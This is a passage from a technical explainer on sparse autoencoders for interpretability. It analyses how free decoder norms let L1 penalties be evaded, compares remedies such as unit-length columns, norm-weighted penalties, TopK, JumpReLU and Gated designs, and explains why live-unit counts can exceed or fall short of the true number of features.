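The clearest comparison of how many units stay active comes from a different kind of autoencoder, where the norm constraint increased the number. *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization* (Jiang and de la Iglesia, 2021), a university course project, studied a variational autoencoder with a linear decoder. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a probability distribution for each hidden unit instead of a single activation, and the decoder reconstructs the input from a random sample from those distributions.

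Two versions of the autoencoder, each with 450 hidden units, were trained on 16 by 16 pixel patches of natural images. One version reset every decoder column to length 1 after each gradient step, and the other left the norms free.

| | Free norms | Columns of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Units above the activity cutoff | 154 | 374 |
| Units below the cutoff | 296 | 76 |
| Mean squared error on test images | 0.00875 | 0.00769 |

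With free norms, the 296 less active units had extremely short columns that looked like random noise, while most of the others resembled edge detectors. With the constraint, the 76 units below the cutoff mainly represented single pixels, so they weren't useless. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, only 7 of 100 randomly sampled columns had large norms without the constraint, while all 100 columns sampled with it looked like parts of pen strokes.

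The exact counts need some caution because the paper describes the cutoff of 0.5 in two ways, as a limit on the standard deviation of a unit's activation over the test set and as a limit on its highest activation on any test image. The paper also states that the two versions shared a new encoder and a reweighted loss, but some captions call the unconstrained version the "original" model, so it is unclear whether the norm constraint was the only difference.

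Jiang and de la Iglesia suspect that without the constraint a few columns get most of the gradient and the rest never develop. This is similar to the competition described above, in which units with long columns have an advantage. But their model has no L1 penalty, and it can't evade its own penalty by rescaling. That penalty measures how far each unit's distribution is from a fixed one centred on zero, so it grows without limit if the encoder shrinks the unit's distribution towards a single point. The experiment is therefore evidence that free norms can leave many units unused, but it doesn't show how far an L1-trained autoencoder exploits those norms.

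Variational autoencoders can also shorten columns for a separate reason. Lu and colleagues show that an unneeded unit in such a model outputs random noise, which adds more squared error the longer the unit's column is, as in Olshausen's 1996 analysis. A linear decoder removes this noise by shrinking the column to zero. If the column's length is fixed, the encoder has to make the unit's output less noisy instead, which may be why the constraint left more units active. Lu and colleagues assume a different fixed distribution from the one in the experiment, but the very short columns that Jiang and de la Iglesia found fit this explanation. A ReLU unit in an ordinary sparse autoencoder can output exactly zero, so its column doesn't have to shrink to remove noise.

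*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) gives further evidence that a few large units can dominate, this time through encoder norms in TopK autoencoders. In one variant without a constraint on the encoder rows, 93.5 percent of the units died and the reconstruction captured only about 30 percent of the variance. Units whose rows happened to grow large took most of the k places, so units with smaller rows received little gradient. In another family of variants, which restored the size of the output separately, norm constraints on the encoder and decoder made hardly any difference. None of these autoencoders had an L1 penalty, so units can dominate through their norms even without one.

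The closest comparison with an actual L1 penalty is also on MNIST. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained sparse autoencoders with 1,568 units on 784-pixel images, using three random seeds, and checked whether different seeds produced similar decoder columns. The share of units with a close match in another run (a cosine similarity above 0.7) was 3.57 percent without the norm constraint and 48.28 percent with it. However, only the constrained runs started with the decoder equal to the transpose of the encoder, which could by itself make the columns more consistent. The comparison also doesn't report how many units were live.

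For language models, the case for constraining decoder norms rests mainly on the rescaling argument. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use it to justify the constraint, and *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) calls the constraint particularly important for autoencoders with an L1 penalty for the same reason. Published experiments that isolate the constraint's effect seem to be rare. No well-known study appears to train the same plain-L1 autoencoder on a language model with and without the constraint and report both live counts.

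Anthropic's notes come closest to a comparison on language models, but the two setups differ in the penalty as well as the constraint. The earlier setup, from Bricken and colleagues, fixed the decoder columns at length 1, and very wide autoencoders trained this way often had many dead or nearly identical units. The newer setup leaves the norms free but multiplies each activation by its decoder norm in the penalty, so rescaling doesn't lower the penalty. Fewer than 1 percent of its units were dead at the end of training, meaning inactive on 10 million samples. Anthropic considered the change to the norms and penalty the most important one, but it also changed the initialisation and other parts of training, and it didn't test every choice separately.

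Other results with the same penalty show how much those other choices can matter. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, also used free norms and the norm-weighted penalty, on two language models. About 20 percent of units were dead in their standard ReLU autoencoders with roughly 4,000 units. Almost none were dead when they forced the dot product of each unit's encoder row and decoder column to equal 1. Units can also die in large numbers without an L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues, using TopK, found up to 90 percent of units dead without countermeasures. With a matched initialisation and an extra loss term that trains dead units, only 7 percent were dead in an autoencoder with 16 million units.

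## Which changes to training stop the evasion, and what does each cost?

Norm gaming requires decoder columns that can grow and a penalty that ignores their length, so changing either one stops it. Most researchers either fix every column at length 1 or multiply each activation by its column's length in the penalty, and the two remedies have the same best solutions. Both make the L1 penalty effective again, but they also bring back shrinkage, where the autoencoder underestimates the magnitudes of active units. Penalising long columns only limits norm gaming, but it also increases the loss that duplicate units add. TopK and threshold autoencoders do not need the L1 penalty.

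### Fixing every column at length 1

The simplest remedy is to divide each decoder column d_i by its length ‖d_i‖ after every training step. The encoder weights need no constraint. Multiplying a unit's activation by c while preserving the reconstruction would change its column's length to 1/c, so only c = 1 satisfies the constraint. Training can then lower a unit's penalty only by lowering its activation, which changes the reconstruction, and the effective penalty is λ for every unit.

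The constraint on column length interacts badly with Adam. Bricken and colleagues at first reset the lengths after each step, which undoes any lengthening but leaves the part of the gradient that caused it in Adam's running averages. That part rarely goes away, because an L1 penalty leaves the reconstruction slightly too small along each active column, and a longer column would reduce the error. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a persistent gradient toward lengthening a column also shrinks the steps that change its direction.

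Bricken and colleagues therefore remove the part of the gradient that lies along the column before passing it to Adam. If g_i is the gradient for a column d_i of length 1, they replace it with

g_i − (g_i · d_i) d_i.

For a decoder column (0.6, 0.8) and a gradient (1, 0), removing the part of the gradient parallel to the column leaves (0.64, −0.48), which is at right angles to the column. "Towards Monosemanticity" reports a "small but real" reduction in the total loss from this correction, and Gao and colleagues also use it. The column still needs to be reset to unit length after each step. Even a step exactly at right angles makes it slightly longer, and Adam's steps aren't exactly at right angles because Adam scales each entry separately.

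Limiting each decoder column's length to at most 1 would also work, because the penalty pushes live columns up to the limit, as in dictionary learning. Other researchers had suggested this variant because it can help to tell productive directions from unproductive ones. Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected it to have no systematic effect on performance and used exact unit lengths for simplicity.

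It is easy to normalise the decoder along the wrong axis, because some code stores it with one column per unit and some with one row per unit. This mistake scales the m weights that feed each output entry to length 1. A single unit's decoder vector can then be as long as √n, or about 22.6 for n = 512, if the other units' vectors are short enough.

Normalising only the whole matrix is also not enough. In an autoencoder with 4,096 units, the code might keep the sum of the squared column lengths at 4,096. Whenever the live units' columns grow, rescaling the matrix shrinks every column, including those of dead units. If 4,000 units are dead and their columns have shrunk to nearly nothing, the other 96 columns can have an average squared length of 42.7, or a length of about 6.5 each. Their effective penalty is then less than a sixth of λ. Printing the shortest and longest column norms catches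 both mistakes, since each norm should be 1.

Unit-length decoder columns remain common. They are a default in SAEBench, a benchmark suite for sparse autoencoders, according to Jedryszek and Crook. Enforcing this constraint takes little computation but requires custom steps in the training loop.

### Multiplying each activation by its column's length

Anthropic's April 2024 notes leave the column lengths free and change the penalty to

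λ(f_1‖d_1‖ + f_2‖d_2‖ + … + f_m‖d_m‖).

This is the norm-weighted L1 penalty. If a unit's activation becomes cf_i and its column becomes d_i/c, its penalty becomes

λ × cf_i × ‖d_i‖/c = λf_i‖d_i‖,

which is what it was before. The squared error doesn't change either, so rescaling has no effect on the loss.

The drift from the previous section disappears too. The slope of the loss with respect to c is now zero, so under gradient flow the difference between a unit's squared encoder norm (including the bias) and its squared decoder norm stays constant. In the one-unit example, the loss becomes (1 − ad)² + λad. Starting from a = d = 1 with λ = 0.1, both weights fall to about 0.975, and their product settles at 0.95. The decoder no longer grows as the encoder shrinks, because the penalty now acts on both.

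After training, a step called folding gives every column length 1 without changing the autoencoder's output:

- multiply w_i by ‖d_i‖
- multiply b_i by ‖d_i‖
- divide d_i by ‖d_i‖.

The decoder bias stays the same. A unit with an activation of 0.5 and a column of length 4 ends up with an activation of 2 and a column of length 1. Anthropic folds its autoencoders to simplify later analysis. (A column of length zero has no direction to keep, so the code has to treat its unit as dead.)

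Folding also shows that the first two remedies have the same lowest possible loss and the same best codes. It turns any autoencoder with free columns into one with unit-length columns without changing the reconstruction or the norm-weighted penalty, and with unit-length columns the norm-weighted penalty is the plain L1 penalty. Norm-weighting therefore can't fix any fault in the L1 penalty that unit-length columns leave in place. The two remedies can still lead to different results, because gradient descent takes a different path when the column lengths can vary. For instance, a short column passes a weaker gradient back to the encoder.

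If an autoencoder was trained with plain L1 and free decoder norms, folding those norms into its activations afterward makes the activations comparable with those of other autoencoders. But it can't make the code sparser, because the weakened penalty has already influenced which units are active.

Anthropic combined the new penalty with several other choices:

- Each decoder column starts in a random direction with a length between 0.05 and 1, and 0.1 is "likely reasonable in most cases".
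- The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder.
- λ rises from 0 to its final value over the first 5 percent of training, and 5 is a reasonable default.
- There is no weight decay and no resetting of dead units.
- A single constant rescales the data so that the average length of an input is √n.

The last choice, how to scale the inputs, determines the effect of a given λ. Doubling every input quadruples the squared error for the same relative error but only doubles the penalty. For n = 512, the average input has length 22.6. With λ = 5 and decoder columns of length 1, a unit switches off when the input's component along its column is below 2.5, about 11 percent of the average input's length.

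With this setup, λ clearly controls sparsity. For an autoencoder with 131,072 units trained on a one-layer language model, Anthropic reports average L0s of about 100, 39 and 20 at λ = 2, 5 and 10. The normalised squared error rose from 0.031 to 0.066 and then 0.131. There is no free-norm version for comparison, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the control comes from the new penalty.

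The penalty doesn't always keep the share of dead units under 1 percent, as Anthropic reported. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the same penalty with λ = 5 on Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger language model. They note that the norm factor prevents the autoencoder from "cheating" by making activations small and decoder weights large.

| Width | Dead units | Live units (approximate) |
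|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

For all three autoencoders, the measure of dead units is the one used in the April 2024 notes. The penalty prevents evasion through decoder norms at every width, but many units can still die for other reasons.

Other groups quickly adopted the norm-weighted penalty. Gao and colleagues used unit-length columns for their ReLU baselines on GPT-2 but switched to norm-weighting for those on GPT-4. Brzozowski and Chung still used the norm-weighted penalty in 2026.

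Anthropic later changed the penalty's shape but kept the norm factor. Anthropic's January 2025 notes replace ReLU with JumpReLU, which outputs its input if that exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise. Each unit has its own learned threshold, θ_i. For the penalty, each unit contributes

λ tanh(4f_i‖d_i‖),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. A unit with a normalised activation of 0.05 contributes 0.20λ, one of 0.5 contributes 0.96λ, and anything much larger contributes almost exactly λ. The penalty therefore nearly counts the strongly active units. On its own, tanh would be as easy to evade as the other penalties that are continuous at zero, but multiplying by the norm prevents this.

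The recipe also adds a very small penalty on inactive units, proportional to how far their input falls below the threshold. (The printed formula uses the activation f_i, but the name "pre-act loss" suggests that it should use the input to JumpReLU.) Anthropic found this extremely helpful in reducing dead units. The column norm multiplies this term too, so rescaling the weights and threshold together doesn't change it.

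Folding a JumpReLU autoencoder also requires multiplying each threshold θ_i by ‖d_i‖. The January notes leave this step out of their folding formulas. For example, a unit with a threshold of 1, a decoder column of length 0.5 and a JumpReLU input of 1.5 is active before folding. Folding reduces the input to 0.75, so if the threshold stays at 1, the unit switches off and the autoencoder's output changes.

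### Penalising long columns

A third remedy keeps the plain L1 penalty and adds weight decay on the decoder, μ(‖d_1‖² + … + ‖d_m‖²), which penalizes long columns. Training can still reduce a unit's L1 penalty by lengthening its column, but only until further lengthening would add more to the weight decay term than it removes from the L1 term.

To find where that happens, let u_i be unit i's mean normalised activation over all inputs, including those where it is zero. If its column has length s, its mean activation is u_i/s, so its total cost is

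λu_i/s + μs².

Rescaling changes s but not u_i. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s³ = λu_i/(2μ), and substituting this back gives a lowest cost of

3(μ/4)^(1/3) (λu_i)^(2/3).

The penalty therefore grows as the two-thirds power of the unit's mean normalised activation, rather than in direct proportion to it, as it does with plain L1 and fixed norms.

This makes extra units increase the penalty. Suppose one unit is active on 2 percent of inputs with a normalised activation of 1, so its mean activation u_i is 0.02. With λ = 0.1 and μ = 0.001, its best column length is 1 and its penalty is 0.003. If two identical units split that activation equally, each has a mean of 0.01, a best column length of 0.79 and a penalty of 0.00189. Their total penalty is 0.00378, which is 26 percent more. In general, splitting a unit into k equal parts multiplies the penalty by k^(1/3). With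 fixed norms and plain L1, the total penalty would be 0.002 for one unit or two.

The extra penalty depends only on the units' mean activations, so it also applies to units that are never active on the same input. Two units that each handle half of the inputs at full activation incur a 26 percent larger penalty than one unit that handles them all. Weight decay therefore discourages a larger dictionary even when the extra units don't make the code for any single input less sparse. Normalising the whole decoder matrix has a similar effect, because the units then share a fixed total of squared length.

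The same property makes rare features expensive. Suppose a feature of strength 1 occurs on a fraction p of inputs and a unit represents it with a normalised activation of v. The unit lowers the average squared error by p(2v − v²) and costs 3(μ/4)^(1/3)(λpv)^(2/3). The gain is largest relative to the cost at v = 1/2, and even there it exceeds the cost only if

p > 4μλ².

With λ = 0.1 and μ = 0.001, giving a unit to a feature that occurs on fewer than one input in 25,000 raises the total loss. That could exclude real features. In one of their autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of units that activate on about one token in 100,000, and they describe nearly all the units in such clusters as interpretable.

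These results assume that weight decay is part of the loss and applies only to the decoder, and that training lasts long enough for the column lengths to settle. If decay also applies to the encoder, splitting a unit in two raises the penalty by between 0 and 26 percent. Some optimisers instead shrink the weights in a separate step after computing Adam's update, which makes the column lengths settle at different values.

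Weight decay on the decoder has no effect if every column is held at length 1, because the sum of the squared lengths is always m, the number of columns. Jedryszek and Crook point this out in their study of weight penalties. They penalise both the encoder and the decoder, so with unit-length columns only the encoder part of a squared penalty has an effect.

The study's closest test of the two-thirds result is on MNIST, with an L1 penalty on the activations and free column lengths. Adding a small squared penalty on all the weights (weight decay) produced a small group of units, each with an encoder row and decoder column that pointed in similar directions. The 250 best-aligned units out of 1,568 accounted for most of the reconstruction. This would be expected if weight decay favours a few frequently active units, but the study doesn't report how many of the others were still activating. The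 penalty on the encoder weights may also have contributed.

On Pythia-70M, a small language model, they used TopK autoencoders with unit-length columns. With k = 40, a squared weight penalty reduced the number of "alive" units from 16,384 to 1,699. (They call a unit alive if the cosine similarity between its encoder row and decoder column exceeds 0.1, so this isn't a live count based on activations.)

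The two-thirds result can't explain this drop, because these autoencoders had neither an L1 penalty nor free norms. The drop probably happens because a unit outside the top k receives no gradient from the squared error while weight decay keeps shrinking its encoder row, which makes it less likely to reach the top k again. The surviving units were more consistent across random seeds, but 115 of the 300 sampled didn't receive a valid automatic explanation, compared with none of 300 without weight decay. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit came from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't train a smaller autoencoder without weight decay to check.

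### Dropping the L1 penalty

A TopK autoencoder has no penalty to evade, so Gao and colleagues call normalising its decoder columns optional. They say an L1 autoencoder needs either normalisation or a norm-weighted penalty. They still normalise the columns in their TopK autoencoders because doing so slightly lowers the squared error, though they don't explain why it does.

One possible reason is that rescaling a unit can change whether TopK keeps it, even though the loss doesn't reward rescaling. TopK ranks units by activation, which doesn't measure a unit's contribution when the norms differ. Suppose unit 1 has an activation of 3 and a column of length 0.5, and unit 2 has an activation of 2 and a column of length 1. Their normalised activations, f_i‖d_i‖, are 1.5 and 2, so unit 2 contributes more, but with k = 1 the autoencoder keeps unit 1. Giving every column unit length prevents this,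 as would ranking units by normalised activation.

TopK autoencoders use the same k for every input, and Gao and colleagues found that they can also overfit to the k used in training. Allowing slightly more than k active units at test time improves the reconstruction, but allowing many more makes it substantially worse. Training on a sum of losses with different values of k fixes this but gives slightly worse results at the original k.

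A threshold autoencoder can use a different number of units on each input. It can combine JumpReLU with a penalty of λ times L0, which norm gaming can't lower. (Rescaling a unit by c now means multiplying its threshold by c as well.)

The thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change in one usually has no effect, so its true gradient gives no useful direction. Researchers use a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an invented gradient when a unit's input is close to its threshold. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe does this when the input is within 1 of the threshold on either side, whatever the column length.

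This substitute gradient depends on scale. If a unit with a threshold of 1 is rescaled by c = 0.01, its threshold becomes 0.01, and an input that was 50 above the threshold is now only 0.5 above it, well inside the window. The loss doesn't change, but the threshold now receives a gradient from many more inputs. Training can therefore depend on scale even when the loss doesn't, so keeping the columns near a standard length is useful even with an L0 penalty.

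The next table compares how much each penalty increases when two units replace one whose normalised activation is 1. In the first case, both new units are active on the same inputs, each with half the original activation. In the second, each is active on a different half of those inputs, with the full activation.

| Penalty | Two units active together | Two units taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| L1 with unit-length columns, or norm-weighted L1 | No change | No change |
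| L1 with weight decay on the decoder | 26% more | 26% more |
| Anthropic's tanh penalty | 93% more | No change |
| L0 | 100% more | No change |

TopK has no penalty, so it doesn't fit in the table. It keeps at most k units active for each input, so two units that are active together take up two of the k places.

Later in 2024, Anthropic compared TopK autoencoders and Gated autoencoders (described below) with its standard L1 autoencoders. The TopK and Gated designs reconstructed activations better at a given L0 and had more units that activate often. With an average L0 of 38, the standard autoencoder had 360 units active on more than one token in 1,000. A Gated autoencoder with an L0 of 37 had 4,998, and a TopK autoencoder with k = 50 had 8,076.

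In a run with k = 100, dozens of units activated on more than one token in ten, and most of them had no clear meaning. But when Anthropic staff scored 100 units without knowing which autoencoder each came from, they found no discernible difference in quality between the methods. These results led Anthropic to reconsider tanh penalties, which it had rejected because the units seemed harder to interpret.

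### The price of an L1 penalty that works

Unit-length columns and norm-weighting both stop the autoencoder from evading the L1 penalty, but they also bring back in full an error that norm gaming hides. Every active unit's normalised activation comes out λ/2 too small, as in the earlier example, where a feature of strength 1 comes out as 1/2 at λ = 1.

The L1 penalty shrinks weak and strong features by the same amount, so weak ones lose a larger share of their strength. With λ = 0.1, a feature of strength 1 loses 5 percent and a feature of strength 0.2 loses 25 percent. The tanh penalty largely avoids shrinking strong features because it is almost flat at high activations. At a normalised activation of 1, its slope is about 0.005λ, compared with λ for L1.

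Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage by asking how much the reconstructions as a whole are too small. Their measure is

γ = (average of ‖x̂‖²) / (average of x̂ · x).

Dividing every reconstruction by γ minimises the squared error, so γ is 1 if there is no overall bias and less than 1 if there is shrinkage. In the example with λ = 1, it is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. For two of their L1 autoencoders on layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, γ was 0.874 at an L0 of about 46 and 0.773 at an L0 of about 10, where λ was three times as large. (Some of their other L1 runs had values above 1, often when most units were dead, so γ doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.)

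In another test for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues kept the decoder and the set of active units fixed and searched for the activations that minimised the squared error. These were higher on average than the encoder's activations in ReLU autoencoders, but not in TopK autoencoders.

A Gated autoencoder keeps an L1 penalty but stops it from shrinking the output. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed it to separate an encoder's two jobs, deciding which units are active and estimating how active they are. Only the first job needs the penalty. Each unit has a gate value, π_i, and a separate magnitude, both computed from the input. The unit outputs its magnitude if π_i is above zero, and outputs zero otherwise.

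The loss has three parts:

- the squared error of the normal reconstruction, which uses the magnitudes
- an L1 penalty on the positive gate values
- the squared error of a second reconstruction, which uses the positive gate values as activations.

The third part is necessary because the gate is a step function, so the normal reconstruction gives it no gradient. If only the penalty acted on the gates, nothing would train them to open. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a frozen copy of the decoder for the second reconstruction, so its shrunken activations don't affect what the decoder learns. Letting this part train the decoder made the results worse.

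For a feature of strength 1 and λ = 1, the gate value settles at 1/2, just as an ordinary activation would. Any value above zero opens the gate, so the magnitude can still be 1. In tests on a one-layer language model, γ was close to 1 for Gated autoencoders.

The two encoder paths share directions but have a separate scale and bias for each unit, which adds only two parameters per unit. This sharing makes a Gated encoder mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder. Each training update takes about 50 percent more computation because the decoder runs twice. Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary autoencoders 50 percent more units to make the comparison fair. At many places in the models they tested, Gated autoencoders still needed only about half the L0 to preserve the language model's predictions equally well.

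Correcting shrinkage explains only a small part of that improvement. They also took ordinary L1 autoencoders, froze the encoder and decoder directions, and trained only a new scale and shift for each unit. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap between these autoencoders and the Gated ones. The L1 penalty had apparently led the ordinary autoencoders to learn worse directions, which rescaling after training cannot fix.

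A Gated autoencoder can still evade the penalty if the norms of its decoder columns are unconstrained. Shrinking the gate values and magnitudes while lengthening the columns lowers the penalty without changing either reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues fix the column norms at 1 for this reason. In its comparison, Anthropic instead left the norms unconstrained and used the norm-weighted penalty, which for a Gated autoencoder is λ times the sum of the positive gate values, each multiplied by its column's norm.

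With this combination, if the penalty can change the decoder's column lengths but the second reconstruction can't, the penalty keeps shortening the columns and the encoder weights keep growing to compensate. Freezing the decoder in both parts of the loss, or in neither, removes this drift.

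## With the norms fixed, does L1 find the true number of features?

It doesn't. When every decoder column has length 1, training can no longer lower the L1 penalty by rescaling, but the penalty still depends on the total activation and not on how many units produce it. Two copies of a unit can share a feature at no extra cost, and units that stand for combinations of features can make the penalty smaller. The live count can therefore end up well above the number of true features. It can also end up below that number, because units die for reasons unrelated to how many features the data contains. (The norm-weighted penalty has the same best codes as unit-length columns, so all of this applies to it too.)

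### A second copy costs nothing

Suppose two units both have a feature's direction d as their decoder column. If their activations are f_1 and f_2, they add (f_1 + f_2)d to the reconstruction and λ(f_1 + f_2) to the loss. Both terms depend only on the sum, so every way of dividing the activation between the two units has the same loss as giving it all to one. When the second unit activates, the first can activate less by the same amount, which cancels the added penalty. The usual argument for why spare units die is based only on the penalty that the second unit adds.

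Whether the second unit dies depends on where training starts. While both units are active on the same inputs, their encoder rows receive the same gradient, so plain gradient descent changes both activations equally. With a = 1 and λ = 0.1, the best total activation is 0.95. If the units start at 0.9 and 0.4, the total is 0.35 too high, so each falls by 0.175 and both stay alive, at 0.725 and 0.225. If they start at 1.2 and 0.1, the second unit reaches zero and dies, and the first settles at 0.95. Anthropic's early autoencoders, which had unit-length decoder columns, contained nearly identical units, as one would expect if splitting a feature between copies adds no L1 penalty.

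Other penalties do distinguish between these codes. The table shows four penalties on an activation of 1 that two units divide in different ways.

| Penalty on one input | 1 and 0 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 1 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of square roots | 1 | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| L0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A squared penalty is lowest when the units share the activation equally. A concave penalty, such as the square root, has a slope that falls as the activation grows, so it is lowest when a single unit carries all of the activation. L1 is linear, so both arrangements give the same penalty.

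Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a squared penalty spreads activity across units in practice. They trained TopK autoencoders with 2,048 units and k = 256 on a one-layer language model, using 13 random seeds for each setting. If every unit were used equally, each would be selected on 12.5 percent of tokens. The penalty reduced the share of units selected at less than a tenth of that rate from 75.4 percent to almost zero, but it also reduced the variance explained from 90.0 to 84.6 percent. Counting live units could hardly have shown this difference, because 99.3 percent of the units in the unpenalised autoencoders were selected at least once in a million tokens.

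### Extra units can lower the penalty

Copies only leave the loss unchanged. Units for combinations of features can reduce it.

Take two true features with orthogonal directions e_1 and e_2, each either absent or present with strength 1. Write x_1 and x_2 for their values, 0 or 1. An autoencoder with one unit per feature reconstructs every input exactly. So does an autoencoder with these three units:

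- ReLU(x_1 − x_2), with decoder column e_1
- ReLU(x_2 − x_1), with decoder column e_2
- √2 ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1), with decoder column (e_1 + e_2)/√2.

All three columns have length 1.

| Features present | Two true units | L1 sum | Three units | L1 sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Second only | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

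The three-unit code lowers the L1 sum by 0.59 whenever the features occur together and leaves it unchanged on every other input. It therefore has the lower loss, so two true features produce three live units. Shrinkage hardly affects the comparison. With λ = 0.1, the lowest possible loss on an input with both features is 0.195 with the two true units and 0.139 with the composite unit.

Replacing L1 with L0 doesn't help here, because the composite code also has the lower L0 (one active unit instead of two).

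A composite unit lowers the L1 penalty by more when more features occur together. If k orthogonal features are all present with strength 1, the L1 sum is k with separate units and √k with one composite unit. Many composites are possible, since 100 features form 4,950 pairs. But two independent features that each occur on 1 percent of inputs occur together on only one input in 10,000, so a composite for them would lower the average penalty by only 0.00006λ. Composites of features that often occur together would lower it much more.

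The three-unit code is exact only for features that are either on or off. If their strengths vary, the third unit would have to output √2 times the smaller of x_1 and x_2, which a single ReLU unit can't compute. A composite can still help, but it introduces some error.

How far could this go? If the reconstruction is exact and the decoder bias is zero, the triangle inequality gives

‖x‖ = ‖f_1 d_1 + … + f_m d_m‖ ≤ f_1 + … + f_m.

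So the L1 sum is at least the length of the input, and it equals that length only when every active unit's column points in the direction of the input. The L1 penalty can therefore reach its lowest possible value only if there is a unit for every direction in which some input lies.

For a finite set of different inputs, all of length 1, an encoder can do this exactly. Give input x_k its own unit with the activation

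ReLU((x · x_k − t)/(1 − t)),

where t is below 1 but at least as large as the dot product of any two different inputs. The unit outputs 1 on x_k and 0 on every other input. A million inputs then produce a million live units, each of which activates once. Without a decoder bias, no other code that reconstructs every input exactly has a lower loss. (Shrinking each activation to 1 − λ/2 lowers the loss slightly further, from λ to λ − λ²/4, but the number of live units stays at a million.) Real autoencoders have far fewer units than training inputs, so they can't memorise the data like this. But the example shows that the loss can keep falling long after the autoencoder has a unit for every true feature.

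### Composites, splitting and absorption

Training does find composites, at least in very small models. In a 2024 experiment, researchers stored four features in two dimensions and trained autoencoders with unit-length columns on the resulting data. The features formed two pairs, and every input contained exactly one feature from each pair. The features in each pair pointed in opposite directions along one axis, so the inputs filled a square whose axes were the true features. When the features' strengths varied independently, the autoencoders almost always learned the square's four diagonal directions instead of the true features.

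This happens because the diagonals have a lower L1 sum. If each strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average L1 sum is 1 for four units along the axes and 0.94 for four units along the diagonals. Nearly every input activates two units in either case, so the L1 penalty selects the wrong directions even though they don't improve L0.

In a second version, the two features on each input always had equal strength. Only one of five autoencoders found any true features. This is weaker evidence, because every input lay on a diagonal, and the diagonals are arguably the real features of such data. When three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature, the autoencoders found the true features more often, but no choice of learning rate and λ made this reliable.

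Composites can also raise the number of units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might use six units, two of which activate for a blue square. A larger one might use nine, one for each combination, so that only one activates. If the colour and shape directions are orthogonal and equally strong, this change lowers the L1 sum by 29 percent, as in the three-unit example.

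Feature splitting is a related effect, in which several specific units in a wider autoencoder replace one general unit in a narrower one. Bricken and colleagues found a unit for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) that became three units in a larger autoencoder, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. Splitting does not raise the L1 penalty if only one of the new units is active at a time, so even a small gain in reconstruction accuracy lowers the total loss.

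Suppose a feature of strength 1 points 10 degrees to one side of its average direction in one context and 10 degrees to the other side in another. With λ = 0.1, a single unit along the average direction gives a loss of 0.126, while two units, one for each context, give 0.0975. The loss is lower with two units whether we count these as two features or as one feature with some variation, which is partly a matter of definition.

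Splits don't always follow a distinction that a person would recognise. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, trained autoencoders on GPT-2's activations for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The repeated name can come either first or second in the opening clause, but the autoencoders often used ten or more units to represent this two-valued property. Each unit activated on a small subset of the sentences with the repeated name in the same position, and these subsets barely overlapped and had no clear meaning.

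Ordinary overfitting doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because autoencoders trained with different seeds or different data learned similar units more often than chance. Makelov and colleagues also reproduced the effect with synthetic data from two round Gaussian clusters, for which the ideal autoencoder would have two units, one per cluster. They found that a wide autoencoder with suitably chosen random weights has a lower total loss than the ideal one, whatever the L1 coefficient, even with unlimited data. This fits the triangle inequality above, because two columns can match only the centres of the clusters, while more columns can come closer to the individual points.

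Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. A unit appears to represent a general feature but fails to activate on certain inputs because a more specific unit supplies the general feature's direction on those inputs. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* describes an example from Gemma Scope, a published set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 language models. One unit seems to activate on tokens that start with S but stays off for "short".

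The post reproduces this with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions and an autoencoder with exactly four units. When the features occurred independently, each unit learned one of them almost perfectly. The next run allowed one feature to occur only when a more common one was also present. These were the resulting activations:

| Features present | Unit for the common feature | Unit for the rarer feature |
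|---|---|---|
| Common feature only | 0.99 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1.42 |

The activation of 1.42 is close to √2, the value for the composite unit in the three-unit code. Here two units are enough, because the rarer feature never occurs alone. All four units were alive, so the live count matched the true number of features, four, even though one unit had learned a composite.

Raising the L1 coefficient λ made absorption worse. In another run, the rarer feature occurred without the common one 5 percent of the time. When both features were present, both units still activated at λ = 0.005, but only the composite unit activated at λ = 0.02. When the rarer feature appeared alone, the composite unit had an activation of 0.70 and so reconstructed roughly half of each feature. A spare unit could have removed that error by representing the rarer feature on its own, but the autoencoder would then have had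 three live units for two features.

Forcing each unit's encoder row to equal its decoder column removed absorption in these experiments, even with ten features in nine dimensions, though the squared error was then no longer zero. This restriction also rules out the three-unit code, because its first unit has the encoder row (1, −1) and the decoder column (1, 0). It doesn't prevent exact copies, which can have matching rows and columns. The post doesn't test the restriction on a language model.

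### The experiment that suggested otherwise

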